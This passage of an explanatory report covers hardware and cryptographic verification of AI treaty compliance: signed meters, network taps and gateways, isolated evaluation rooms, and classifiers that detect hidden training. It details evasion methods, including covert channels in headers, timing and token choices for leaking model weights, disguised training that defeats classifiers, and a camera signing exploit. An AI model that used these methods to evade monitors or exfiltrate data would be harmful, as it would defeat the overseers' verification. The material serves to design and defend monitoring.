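The rack meter takes 86,400 readings a day, which fill a 0.7 MB file. At the same rates, the general version would need about an hour to make a proof for one day and two hours to check it, and would send about 900 MB. The fast version would need less than half a second to make the proof and three seconds to check it, but it can only do weighted sums, and the 72-hour rule is not a weighted sum. The fast version would work well for a cap on the rack's total energy use, with a weight of 1 for every reading, if the monitored party did not mind disclosing the total. Negotiators could therefore consider proof time when they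 word a rule, since the wording can make the proof thousands of times faster or slower.

The meter has to do extra work too. Microsoft's *Privacy-friendly smart metering*, a guide for manufacturers, describes a meter that signs its readings in batches to keep the added traffic low. The customer's device rebuilds the commitments from the readings and a shared key, so the meter never sends them. A 256-byte signature adds 67% to a day's data but only about 2% to a month's. In the protocol by Jawurek and colleagues, the meter sends the commitments, and daily traffic rises from 384 bytes to about 27,000. Danezis says even 8-bit microcontrollers could do the meter's calculations in the time available.

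For the rack meter, hashing a whole day's file once is simpler than computing a commitment every second. But separate commitments let the customer open a few and keep the rest closed. If the parties disagreed about a gap on Wednesday morning, the monitored party could show the readings on either side of it, and the verifying party could check them against the signed commitments.

### The same pattern with other sensors

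In *Towards Ensuring Client-Side Computational Integrity*, Danezis and Livshits generalized the billing protocol. A sensor signs commitments to its data and encrypts the data with a key that only the user has. A cloud service stores both. When the service needs a result, the user's device downloads and decrypts the data, runs the agreed function and returns the answer with a proof. Danezis later described the sensors as "small, simple devices" that do no computation.

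One of their examples is an athlete who wears a sealed bracelet that measures her pulse and movement. Her coach needs to know whether her pulse was above 120 for at least an hour a day and whether she covered five miles. The full record might reveal where she goes and when she visits her boyfriend. Under their scheme, the coach would learn only whether she met the targets.

If the service stores the encrypted readings, it can notice missing ones immediately, before it asks for a result. A verifying party that stored the data could do the same, and the monitored party could not later claim to have lost a file. But the verifying party would then hold an encrypted copy of the full record, and the monitored party would have to trust the encryption for as long as the contents stayed sensitive.

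The functions can be more complicated than a sum or a threshold. Danezis lists proofs that a random forest, a kind of classifier, gave a stated result on hidden data. A classifier that recognises AI training from power readings could in principle run in the same way on the monitored party's own computer. The proof would show that the computer ran the agreed classifier correctly, but the classifier could still misidentify the job.

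The user's device is the weak point for privacy. Danezis acknowledges that it may be insecure or switched off, and that some customers don't have one. Jawurek and colleagues propose putting a small untrusted box, such as a router, on the line between the meter and the supplier. In *A Secure and Private Billing Protocol for Smart Metering*, Eccles and Halak (2017) wrote trial software for two arrangements. In one, the trusted meter does most of the work, and in the other, a third device does the calculations. A state with its own engineers has less reason than a household to want the meter to do the work.

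### Cameras that sign, and edits with proofs

A photograph is harder to sign than a meter reading because it usually changes after it is taken, as when an editor crops it or a website compresses it. *Signing Right Away* (2025) describes a camera design that hashes the final pixels and signs the result, so that anyone can detect a later change. The design uses the format of the C2PA, an industry standard for attaching signed statements about an image's origin. However, *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that recompressing an image invalidates the hash even when the image looks exactly the same.

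An editor's computer can prove that it has an original with a valid camera signature, and that the published picture results from cropping or compressing that original, without revealing the original. *JPEGs Just Got Snipped* (2025) compares several such systems. PhotoProof, by Naveh and Tromer, allows any agreed set of edits. ZK-IMG, by Kang and colleagues, hides the original image. VerITAS, by Datta and colleagues, can handle large images but needs a great deal of computing power and bandwidth. The paper also proposes a signature that remains valid after cropping, which needs fewer computing resources but covers no other edit. As with electricity bills, a method for one simple operation needs far fewer computing resources than a method for almost any operation.

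Treaty inspectors could accept edited pictures from the camera on a sealed door. The monitored party could black out a worker's face and prove that it had changed nothing else, or withhold the picture and prove a fact about it. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) explores proofs about the signed statements attached to an image, for example proving which country a photograph was taken in without revealing the exact place.

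Cameras also have a larger trusted base than electricity meters. In the design from *Signing Right Away*, software in a protected part of the processor turns the sensor's output into a finished picture before the camera signs it, so both sides have to trust that software. If the camera signed the sensor's raw output instead, an outside computer could process it and prove that the processing was done correctly, though the proof would be larger. Either way, the signature would not show that the scene was real, because a camera pointed at a good print of a locked door would still sign the picture.

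### What reached households

In 2016, Rial and colleagues knew of no billing system in use that charged by time of use without revealing the readings to the supplier. European rules for electronic road tolls required the driver's location data. Danezis reported a large Dutch test bed for a related method. It gives the network operator the total consumption of a group of homes without revealing any single home's share, but it does not prove anyone's bill.

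Danezis blames the cost of changing existing systems and of hiring cryptographers, since the companies and regulators involved seldom employ any. The tools were also hard to use. Ordinary engineers cannot write the proofs by hand, so he and others built ZQL, a programming language that produces them automatically. He adds that law enforcement agencies were content to see no increase in privacy.

Image signing has spread further. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* describes the C2PA standard as increasingly adopted, but reports no known earlier work that applied zero-knowledge proofs to the standard's signed statements.

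Electricity suppliers have not deployed this approach, but that is weak evidence about what states would do. A supplier loses little by collecting everyone's readings, and few households can refuse the meter, whereas a state can refuse to sign the treaty. Without deployment, though, the approach lacks the years of field experience that the test-ban stations have had. Nobody knows how often devices would fail to deliver a proof across millions of customers, or how suppliers would tell a broken device from a dishonest customer.

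## The case for hashing everything and examining samples later

A household's computer can prove an electricity bill correct in milliseconds, but checking the network traffic of an AI data centre may mean running a large AI model again. Proofs about work of that size still take a lot of computation, so Cankaya's near-term plan relies on samples. Sensor modules hash everything that crosses the data centre's outside cables and send out only the hashes. When the verifying party picks a hash, the monitored party must bring the matching data into an isolated room on its own premises, where computers belonging to both sides examine the data.

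Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published this plan as a working paper in June 2026, partly to find out where other researchers disagree. Cankaya and colleagues describe the capture device in more detail in a paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. Cankaya considers it almost impossible for rival states to trust the same chip, and neither design requires them to. Researchers have sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, which even an electron microscope would hardly reveal. Each side therefore relies on its own chips and checks everything the other side's chips send out. The only parts both sides have to approve, such as glass fibres, contain no logic.

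The record has to identify each piece of work that the machines did because of the rules Cankaya has in mind. States might agree to run only approved AI models, for example, or never to use AI for fraud or covert propaganda. He expects totals, such as the number of operations in a training run, to give little evidence of whether states are following rules like these.

### One request through the tap

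Suppose a customer sends a question to a model in the data centre, and the model answers in 120 tokens, which are words or pieces of words produced one at a time. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues consider, each token leaves in its own packet, with about 200 bytes of formatting. A network tap on the cable copies the question and the answer along with all other traffic, including other customers' requests, file downloads and the staff's commands.

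Each packet has headers, which hold addresses and sequence numbers, and a payload, which holds the content. The tap reads the headers only to find the payload. It then hashes the payloads in groups, without working out what they contain. With groups of 150 packets, for example, one hash might cover a whole answer and the first 30 tokens of a 70-token answer that follows it. The remaining 40 tokens go into the next hash.

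Hashing packets in groups also stops the verifying party from guessing their contents. A model has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, so if every packet had its own hash, the verifying party could hash each token in its standard wrapping and look up the answer word by word. The rack meter prevents this by adding a secret random number, but this tap doesn't. A single specialised chip that computes 200 trillion hashes a second could guess almost any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. With 100 packets to a hash, guessing becomes infeasible.

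The monitored party stores the payloads for as long as the agreement requires. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 100,000 AI chips producing 200 million tokens a second would fill 1,260 petabytes in a year. The disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the price of the data centre. Most of that data is repetitive formatting, so the actual storage and cost could be far lower.

The monitored party also writes a manifest, a list that matches hashes to contents. For example, it might list some hashes as the answer to a particular request and others as parts of a file download. Without a manifest, the verifying party could only demand long stretches of traffic and hope they contained complete files. Nobody has to trust the manifest, because the computers in the isolated room check it against the data.

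### Why the tap has fixed logic and sends no timestamps

The tap belongs to the verifying party, but it sits in the monitored party's building and handles that party's secrets. The monitored party can also send the tap any data through the cable. Cankaya therefore wants a tap with no software and with circuits that nobody can reprogram. If the tap interpreted files, it would need code for every format, and the monitored party might take control of that code with a carefully malformed file. A tap that only finds payloads and hashes them gives an attacker far less to exploit, and nobody has to replace it when formats change. Cankaya leaves open whether the tap could safely recognise whole files, which would make the verifying party's challenges easier to target.

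The tap doesn't send timestamps because the monitored party could not fully check them. If the tap stamped each hash to the nanosecond, the monitored party could not verify the last three digits, because its own clock would differ slightly. A rigged tap could use those digits to carry about ten bits of stolen data with every hash. Instead, each of the two parties records the time when a hash arrives.

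A hash has no spare digits of this kind. Each group of packets has only one correct hash, which the monitored party can compute from its own copy of the traffic. An optical splitter on the outgoing fibre sends half the light to each side, so both receive the same hashes. If a hash differs from the one the monitored party computed, the tap has either failed or sent something it should not have.

However, a rigged tap could send extra information alongside the hashes by slightly varying the light's wavelength or delaying some pulses. The monitored party therefore puts a relay on the line, which turns the light into an electrical signal and then emits fresh light in batches or at random intervals, so that only the digits get through. The relay could alter the hashes, so another splitter returns a copy of its output to the tap, allowing the verifying party to check for changes. The relay could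 also drop a hash. As a possible defence, Cankaya suggests that the tap sign running summaries of all its hashes so far, which would expose a gap.

The splitters have to work for both sides, but they are easy to inspect. Manufacturers make the simplest kind by fusing the cores of two glass fibres. Either party can look at the joint under a microscope, or pull the part out without warning and take it to a laboratory.

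| Part | Who supplies it | How the other side checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Network tap | Verifying party | The monitored party recomputes every hash |
| Relay for the hashes | Monitored party | The tap compares the relay's output with the hashes it sent |
| Splitters and one-way links | Either party | Both sides inspect them, and they contain no logic |
| Computers in the isolated room | Each party, and a third | All get the same inputs, and nothing leaves unless their results match |

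With this arrangement, the two sides do not have to compete to be the last to handle a device. The verifying party can build the tap in its own factory and keep the monitored party away from it, because the monitored party checks the tap's output and does not need to examine its circuits. The tap still needs guards or cameras once it is in the building, or the monitored party could replace it.

### The isolated room

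Weeks later, the verifying party challenges the hash that covers the customer's request. It doesn't have to challenge many, since a few thousand random choices would very probably expose a party that had misreported one record in a thousand, however large the data centre. Cankaya describes what happens next:

1. The verifying party sends the chosen hash into the room over a one-way link. The device at the far end has no light source, so it cannot answer.
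2. The monitored party supplies the 150 payloads, the manifest entries and whatever else the computers need to run the request again, such as the model and its settings.
3. Each party's computer reassembles the question and the answer, and checks them against the hash and the manifest.
4. Each computer runs the model on the question and checks that it gives the recorded answer.
5. Each applies the agreed rules, for example whether the model is on the approved list and whether the answer served a banned purpose.
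6. The computers compare results. If they agree, the result leaves through splitters and a relay like those on the tap's line.

Cankaya recommends using at least three computers, one from each party and one from a third party, with different hardware and software so that they are unlikely to share a flaw. If they find nothing suspicious, the outgoing message might contain only the hashes examined. If they do, it could identify the hashes of the suspicious data.

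The room is an information barrier, and Cankaya cites CIVET and TRIS as forerunners. Those were single devices that both parties had to trust, whereas here each party can trust its own computer. The room can also answer new questions, because a computer in it would run any program that both parties had signed, and the hashes guarantee that old data are unchanged. A cheat who fools today's software could therefore still be caught by software written five years from now. The monitored party keeps some protection too, because it can veto a new program by refusing to sign it, which it could not do with raw readings it had already handed over.

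Separating capture from evaluation also puts the complicated software where it is easiest to guard. A data centre may need many taps, and each has to keep up with live traffic. The evaluation room may need only three racks of equipment to examine a small fraction of the record, and no customer is waiting for the result.

An examination can fail in three ways. If the monitored party cannot produce data that match the hash, it fails the challenge outright, so an honest party would be wise to keep backups. If the model's output is different the second time, the declaration may be false or the equipment may be faulty, and someone has to investigate. If the computers produce different results from one another, nothing leaves the room, and this also has to be investigated.

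Because all the computers must agree, the monitored party can suppress a damaging verdict by programming its own computer to disagree. The verifying party would then learn only that the computers disagreed. The third computer could help settle who was at fault, but only if the parties had agreed to let the room reveal which computer had differed. A party that often blocked results would attract suspicion, but it would still have turned a proven violation into a technical dispute. Cankaya says the parties need a procedure that reliably ends in a finding of either error or malice, but he doesn't propose one.

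The verifying party can abuse disagreements as well. Its computer handles the model and the customers' data, and could signal a secret by returning a wrong result. Cankaya counts one bit for each such fault, but a computer that could choose which of 1,000 examinations to spoil would convey about ten bits with one wrong result. He proposes that the parties agree on a limit for faults and investigate if it is exceeded. He also wants stricter shielding for the room than for the rest of the data centre, because even a few leaked bits might matter there.

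### A small computer in charge of a fast one

Rerunning a large model takes fast AI chips, which are so complicated that a state may be unable to vouch even for its own, let alone imported ones. Cankaya therefore gives each party a small computer, simple enough for its owner to trust, that controls a fast one. The fast computer does the heavy computation, and nobody has to trust it.

The small computer sends the fast computer the question, the model and the settings, but not the recorded answer. Suppose the recorded answer is "Lisbon", but the model would have answered "Porto", and somebody substituted "Lisbon" to smuggle out a coded message. If a sabotaged AI chip in the fast computer had the recorded answer, it could return "Lisbon" without running the model. Without that answer, the chip's easiest way to try to match the record is to run the model, which gives "Porto". The small computer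 then compares the two answers and finds the mismatch.

Comparing two strings takes very little circuitry, and engineers can prove mathematically that a circuit that small works as intended. Cankaya points to TrustGuard, a research system in which a small "sentry" checks a processor's work before any output leaves the machine. Its developers tested it in simulation and built a prototype of the sentry, whose hardware description is 3,543 lines long.

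The slow chip in *Verifiable ASICs* similarly checks a fast one, but it does so by checking a proof. Withholding the expected answer is a weaker protection than a proof, because the monitored party supplies the model and its settings, and an accomplice among the customers can supply the question. Any of these might contain the answer in a code that a sabotaged chip can read. The verifying party could make this harder by using AI chips from several manufacturers, since all of them would have to contain the same back door.

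### A gateway that rewrites the traffic

Hashing the payloads and examining them later does not detect information hidden in the rest of the signal. Cankaya and colleagues worry that the monitored party could run banned work in the data centre and smuggle the results out in packet headers.

A computer that opens an internet connection picks a port number, which the other end uses to address its replies. Almost any number will work. An outside computer can send one hidden bit with each connection by choosing between ports 5000 and 5001, which comes to about 10 MB a day at 1,000 connections a second. When the data centre opens the connection, it typically picks from some 28,000 ports, so each choice can carry nearly 15 bits. Recording the port numbers would not help, because no later examination could show that the computer should have picked a different one.

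The capture device in the ICML paper, called a Secure Gateway Device, therefore changes the traffic as well as hashing it. Every packet between the data centre and the outside world has to pass through it. The device sets unused bytes to zero and overwrites the header fields that the sender can choose freely. Some of the new values must be random, because an outsider who can predict certain header numbers can hijack a connection. The device takes these values from the coin-tossing scheme, whose results neither party can influence. The two parties generate the numbers in bulk beforehand and use them in strict order, so each can check in the output that the right number appears in the right packet.

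The gaps between packets can carry a message too, so the gateway holds packets for a few milliseconds and releases them on a fixed schedule. Because the monitored party controls all the data centre's connections, it could also hide information in the order their packets leave, which could carry much more than the gaps. Giving each connection a fixed number of packets per interval and a fixed place in the order prevents this.

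All this makes the device much more complicated. If it replaces port 5000 with 41207, the reply comes back addressed to 41207, and the device has to change it back to 5000. In TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic, each side also numbers its data from an arbitrary starting point. If the device replaces that starting point, it has to correct the numbers in every later packet, in both directions, until the connection closes. It needs about 200 bytes of memory for each open connection, besides the buffers and the supply of random numbers.

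Hashing needs much less hardware. Cankaya and colleagues propose using field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the owner configures after manufacture. Twelve hashing circuits could handle about 410 gigabits a second and would take up 13% of a chip that costs around $4,000. But one of these circuits uses about 5,500 of the chip's basic logic units, each made of many transistors, so it is far larger than the 6502 processor that Kütt and Glaser chose for warhead inspections.

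The gateway still makes no judgement about compliance, but it no longer only measures and signs, because it alters what it measures. It also puts the monitored party's business at risk, because if it breaks down, the data centre loses its connection to its customers. For the largest data centres, Cankaya and colleagues expect software on many separate machines to translate the headers, which is hard to reconcile with Cankaya's wish for taps without software.

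The extra circuitry matters less here than in a warhead detector, because each party can compare the gateway's output with what it should have been, rather than trusting it. The safety of the design depends more on those comparisons than on the small size of any device. The main remaining worry is that the monitored party could use the traffic to set off a hidden switch in the verifying party's equipment. FPGAs reduce this danger, since whoever makes the chip doesn't know what circuit it will later hold. Cankaya would also have several taps from different suppliers hash the same traffic and compare results.

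### What can still leak

The model's answers are the largest remaining channel for leaking data. Several words are often suitable at the same point in an answer, and re-running the model may not reproduce the same choice, so a check that allows for small deviations also leaves room for hidden messages. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that in the worst case, with 200,000 AI chips working at full capacity, tens of megabits a second could leak this way, enough to carry a one-terabyte model out of the building in under three days. They expect exact reproduction to prevent most of this leakage.

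The other channels are much narrower. The monitored party could cut off selected answers and blame hardware faults, which might convey about a kilobit a day at normal failure rates. It could also encode information in when connections open and close. However, the design puts no limit on secret instructions going into the data centre, because customers can write whatever they like in their messages.

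A narrow channel is enough to leak a small result. A hidden computation might run for weeks and produce a single yes or no, such as whether a weapon design would work. The gateway makes it hard to take out the results of undeclared work, but it does not directly prevent the work. It is also useless if data can leave the building another way, such as through a hidden radio or signals on the power cables. Cankaya and colleagues leave those routes to physical monitoring. Cankaya thinks holding such channels below a few kilobits a second, with filters and jamming, is far more realistic than eliminating them.

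### Taps between the chips

Baker and colleagues put their network taps deeper inside, between racks, between servers or even between individual AI chips. The taps record random samples of the traffic, including the chips' programs. A separate cluster that both parties have secured reruns some of these programs and compares the samples with what the monitored party declared. The taps could reveal hidden work even if its results never left the building.

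The difficulty is the volume of data. The links between AI chips carry terabytes a second, and some are proprietary or sealed in the same package as the chip, so manufacturers would have to redesign them to allow taps. Links between servers carry around 100 gigabytes a second and are easier to reach, but taps there capture less of what the chips do. Baker and colleagues estimate that the data from a single tap would fill a one-terabyte disk every 0.1 to 10 seconds. But Cankaya and colleagues estimate the entire outgoing traffic of 100,000 AI chips at only 40 gigabytes a second.

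At the outer boundary, the tap can hash everything and the monitored party can keep all the data, so the verifying party can choose its samples months later. Inside that boundary, the taps have to sample data as it passes, and anything they skip can't be examined later. If the monitored party could predict which data they would sample, it could hide banned work in the rest.

The plans also differ in what the parties have to trust. Baker and colleagues want both sides to vet the taps, oversee their manufacture, scan the finished devices and take some of them apart. Cankaya's splitters and comparisons are meant to make most of that unnecessary. Baker and colleagues also describe the analysis as an unsolved problem, since nobody yet knows how to show from chip-level traffic that a cluster ran only the declared program. Questions and answers at the boundary are much easier to interpret than that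 traffic.

That advantage applies mainly when a model is serving customers. For that work, Cankaya would draw the boundary around groups of a few hundred chips, with a tap on each group's connection to the outside. During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange intermediate results, and little of interest might leave the cluster until the model is finished. The boundary would then have to enclose the whole training cluster, or the taps would have to be on the internal links. Cankaya too expects to fall back on random samples there. An agreement that limits training would therefore face much the same problems under either plan.

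### How far the hardware has got

Many of the parts are already in use elsewhere. The German stock exchange, Deutsche Börse, has installed 60 devices that copy, timestamp and store its network traffic. Cankaya and colleagues point out that exchanges also deal with people who try to hide what they do. About 100 American telecommunications providers use a device that copies traffic for lawful interception. Researchers at Rice University reprogrammed a network switch to build NetWarden, which removes hidden messages from packet headers and timing. It could handle links of 100 gigabits a second and track 200,000 connections.

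None of these was designed for use between hostile states. Cankaya thinks a treaty would need a version of NetWarden wired into an FPGA, and wrote in June 2026 that nobody had made one. He considered high-speed hashing on such chips mostly solved in research, but knew of no commercial product.

Amodo Design, an engineering company, has compared ways of tapping data-centre networks and is now studying whether splitters work on the fastest links. A splitter takes part of the light, and the remaining signal may be too weak for the receiver to read reliably. If splitters work on these links, states could tap the links inside data centres quickly and at a reasonable cost; otherwise, taps may have to stay at the outer boundary.

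Nobody has reported a test of the complete gateway in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues' software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, some 2,600 times too slow for a single 100-gigabit link. They say the design still needs to be validated empirically and attacked by security specialists. They expect a demonstration to need only one AI server, one gateway and one server for the checks, and to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Cankaya wants the finished system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

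A demonstration would also have to deal with problems that a drawing leaves out. Cankaya doesn't yet know how to install and power the taps without creating a weakness that one side could exploit. It is also unclear how the taps could raise an alarm that the building's owner cannot silence when their outputs don't match. Attackers can build their own copy of the system and practise on it in secret until they find a method that works.

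## What a signed record can and cannot show about AI work

Outside software can reach a verdict only if the record the module signs contains enough evidence. The signature adds nothing to that evidence, because a meter clamped to the wrong cable still produces validly signed readings.

### A camera that certified someone else's picture

The Nikon Z6 III can sign its pictures under the C2PA standard, and in September 2025 Adam Horshack got one to sign a picture it had not taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) describes the method. Horshack had two of these cameras and switched on signing in only one. He used the other to photograph a graphic he had made in Photoshop, then moved the memory card to the signing camera. That camera's multiple-exposure mode lays a new exposure over a picture already on the card. He chose the photograph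 of the graphic as the first exposure, and the camera signed the result.

According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), he later converted an AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane into Nikon's raw file format, and the camera signed an exact digital copy of it.

Horshack used an extra function that let a file from outside reach the part of the camera that signs, so he did not need to break the signature or steal a key. A module that only measures and signs lacks such a function, although it would still sign a false signal fed into its sensor. The case also suggests that an extra function that brings in outside data is worse than one that classifies the sensor's own readings. The classifier may get the readings wrong, but the function that brings in outside data can make the device sign something it never measured.

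Nikon had trouble undoing the damage. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon suspended its signing service, which only stopped new users from installing certificates, and then announced that it would revoke every certificate it had issued. Some checking websites still accepted the false pictures, according to heise online's *Photo news*. Under a treaty, everyone who checks records would have to learn of a revoked key and act on it. Revoking the key would also cast doubt on every honest record the module had signed since the flaw appeared.

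### What sets training apart

Even an accurate sensor may not measure what a rule restricts. Many proposed rules restrict training AI models but allow inference, which is running a finished model. In both, the chip runs a forward pass, which computes the model's output. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each of the model's internal numbers, or weights, contributed to the error, and an optimiser update, which changes the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training uses roughly three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text.

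Three kinds of record might reveal the difference, or help to check other rules:

| Record | What it contains | Rules it could help to check | How the monitored party might mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and other physical readings | How much electricity the chips draw, and in what rhythm | Caps on power or computation, limits on training | Run a harmless job with the same rhythm, or break up the rhythm of training |
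| Telemetry from the chip | How busy the chip and its memory are, along with temperature and clock speeds | The same, in more detail | Forge the figures, if it controls the software that reads them |
| Network traffic | What went in and out, once the monitored party opens it | Lists of approved models, bans on certain uses | Keep the work and its results from crossing the tap |

### Telemetry from the chip

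Nvidia's chips can report nine basic figures, such as power draw and memory use, without slowing down. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of chip. The runs included training, inference and unrelated work such as physics simulations and cryptocurrency mining. In 421 of them, the researchers had disguised training as something else. The random-forest classifier they built from the data distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, missing 1.1% of the training and wrongly flagging 3.1% of the rest.

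At that rate, an honest data centre with 10,000 chips serving customers might have about 300 flagged at any moment, so a flag on one chip is only a reason to look closer. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, so software that combines their records can ignore scattered errors. This doesn't work if one harmless program causes the same error on every chip.

The disguises included slowing the chip down, imitating other work and mixing training with inference. To test the classifier on an unfamiliar disguise, the researchers trained it on all but one of 20 families of disguise and tested it on the one left out. Average accuracy was 95.2%, or 92.2% when they included evaders who had studied the classifier. It caught at least 99.6% of disguised training that ran across several chips, which have to exchange results in ways that are hard to hide. It did worst, catching only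 43%, when a single chip mixed long stretches of inference with LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights.

All of this assumes the figures are true. The operator's software normally reads them, and it could invent them or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari therefore want a tamper-resistant way to read the figures and a hardware key to sign them. They also want a secure start-up for the monitoring program, so that nobody can swap in a classifier that labels everything "inference". If the chip only signed the figures and both sides ran the classifier elsewhere, the chip would not have to protect the classifier.

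More detailed telemetry can reveal more than whether a chip is training. WAVE, a system by Xu and colleagues, distinguished families of inference work with 87–93% accuracy using 24 internal counters. But Rahman and Tajdari report that reading those counters made the work take 13 to 54 times as long. There is less evidence on inferring a model's design or size. In a university thesis, Motta (2026) timed small programs running on the same chip as the main job. A classifier could usually identify the broad kind of model from the delays, across 30 models on three chips. Motta also used the method to try to estimate features of the design, but only for convolutional networks, which are used mainly for images.

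### Power readings from outside the chip

An external probe does not rely on the operator's software. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a current probe clamped around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. The probe took ten million readings a second and recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 non-AI jobs. A classifier sorted the traces into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models left out of its training data. The optimiser update was the most recognisable part of training, because the chip's power briefly drops while it waits for memory.

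The researchers then recorded 680 traces of disguised training. The disguises reduced training speed by between 28% and 69%. For each disguise, the table gives the share of training that the classifier caught, first after learning only from undisguised work and then after also learning from the other three disguises.

| Disguise | Undisguised work only | With the other disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting up the optimiser update | 100% | 100% |
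| Slowing the chip | 74–92% | 100% |
| Mixing training with decoy inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Mixing LoRA with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% |

Adding a rule to detect the brief drop in power raised the last figure to at least 98%. But the researchers added the rule after seeing the disguise, so how well it would work against an operator who tried to fill in the drop is unknown. The traces also all came from a single chip.

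These results weaken the case for treating power readings as harmless. The rack meter takes one reading a second, which is far too slow to follow this signal. The classifier worked nearly as well with only one reading in 256, but that is still about 39,000 readings a second. At 8 bytes each, those readings could carry a stolen one-terabyte model out of the building in 37 days. Gargiulo and Kulp also cite attacks that used physical measurements to recover the design and even the weights of neural networks. A monitored party would have good reason to refuse a meter this fast.

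A single meter on the whole site would be less intrusive. In large training runs, thousands of chips compute and communicate in step, so the site's power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) modelled such a meter and found that it could detect this rhythm, but not whether a model was learning. Five loads that were not training scored as training, including inference requests that arrived at regular intervals and an oscillating power controller. A training run whose chips did not work in step scored lower than the regularly timed requests on two of the three tests.

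A decoy could also set off a false alarm from the probe on the chip, by carrying out the optimiser update and discarding the result. An operator may have reason to imitate violations, because after fifty false alarms it will find it easier to explain away a real one.

### Network traffic

Cankaya and colleagues would collect hashes of the monitored party's data. Once that party produces the data, the record contains the questions and answers, which power readings cannot show.

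The timing of encrypted traffic can reveal information even when nobody decrypts the contents. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) sent the same prompt to ten language models and recorded when the encrypted packets of each reply arrived. The timing differed recognizably between models, and for a single model it also varied with the type of question. The verifying party might use these patterns to spot an undeclared model, but they also reveal information about customers that the agreement may not entitle it to know.

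*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests recognising large training runs by the number of chips, their steady use at full speed and their communication patterns. A tap at the outer boundary would miss most of those patterns.

### When the monitored party can read the classifier

Rahman and Tajdari describe an evader with access to the classifier as a disaster scenario, as if a developer had infiltrated the regulator and stolen it. In one test, the evader ran its own copy of the classifier as it worked. It trained only while the copy's estimated probability of training stayed below 30%, and switched to other work when it didn't. Tactics of this kind evaded an earlier version of the classifier up to 94% of the time.

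When both sides can read the analysis software, the monitored party has the classifier from the first day and doesn't need to steal it. *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload* treats this as the normal case and suggests publishing the algorithm while keeping the measurement times and the choice of samples secret. This secrecy could protect spot checks, but it does little for a meter that records all the time.

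A stored raw record offers better protection, because the parties can analyze it with classifiers developed later. After Rahman and Tajdari trained their classifier on examples of the same tactics, it caught all of them. The verifying party could also run a private classifier on signed readings it holds. But that party would have to disclose its method before anyone else could check a resulting accusation, and the monitored party might say it never agreed to that method.

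### Declared work has to add up

Compute accounting, proposed by Baker and colleagues, makes less use of guesses about what an uncooperative operator is doing. The monitored party declares its jobs, and the verifying party checks that they account for all the activity the sensors measured. It goes roughly like this:

1. The monitored party declares what each job was, with the model, data and code.
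2. Computers that both sides have secured rerun parts of the declared jobs to check that the declarations are accurate.
3. Software estimates how much power the declared jobs should have used and adds up the results.
4. The parties compare this sum with the readings from the power meters.

Suppose the meters show that a data centre with 10,000 AI chips used 240 MWh in a day. The declared jobs should have taken 210 MWh, and cooling and idle machines another 18 MWh. That leaves 12 MWh, or 5% of the total, unexplained. If the estimates are accurate to within 1%, the operator needs to explain the gap, but if they are accurate only to within 5%, it may just be estimation error.

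A 5% margin is large for a strict limit on training. Power accounting with that margin could rule out only diversions of more than 5% of the data centre, and with the chips of the earlier example, 5% would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about 23 days.

An operator could also make room for hidden work by declaring a wasteful program. If a job needs 100 MWh but is declared as using 110, the operator can use the other 10 MWh for something else. Baker and colleagues list a related open problem, which is how to predict a job's efficiency and power draw from the job itself and the cluster's specifications. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests counting clock cycles with circuits in the chip, which would measure the work more directly, but both parties would then have to trust those circuits.

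The type of probe that Gargiulo and Kulp used does not register steady current, so it could not supply the total. Accounting needs an ordinary meter on every supply cable. Accounting also covers only data centres the verifying party knows about. Baker and colleagues rely on methods such as whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence agencies to find secret ones.

### Why the same question can get two answers

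Accounting depends on true declarations. The strongest test of a declaration is re-execution, which means running the declared computation again to see whether it gives the recorded output. Ordinary programs give the same output each time, but AI models often don't.

Some of the variation in a language model's output is deliberate. The model gives each possible next token a score, and the software then chooses partly at random among the high-scoring tokens. This choice is easy to repeat if the operator records the seed, the number from which the software generates its random numbers.

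The other reason is rounding. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts from the left, 1,004 rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. AI chips keep more digits, but they add up thousands of products at a time, and the order depends on the type of chip, the software and the number of requests the chip handles at once. When two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then differs too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large model answered the same question 1,000 times with the random choice switched off and produced 80 different answers.

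DiFR deals with this by measuring how far the record departs from a trusted rerun. For each possible token, the software adds a random number to the model's score and picks the token with the highest total. Both sides use the same seed, so they add the same random numbers. The verifying party calculates the totals for itself and subtracts the total of the recorded token from the highest one:

| Possible token | Model's score | Shared random number | Total | Gap if this is the recorded token |
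|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porto | 4.90 | 0.41 | 5.31 | 0 |
| Lisbon | 5.00 | 0.30 | 5.30 | 0.01 |
| Madrid | 3.10 | 0.10 | 3.20 | 2.11 |

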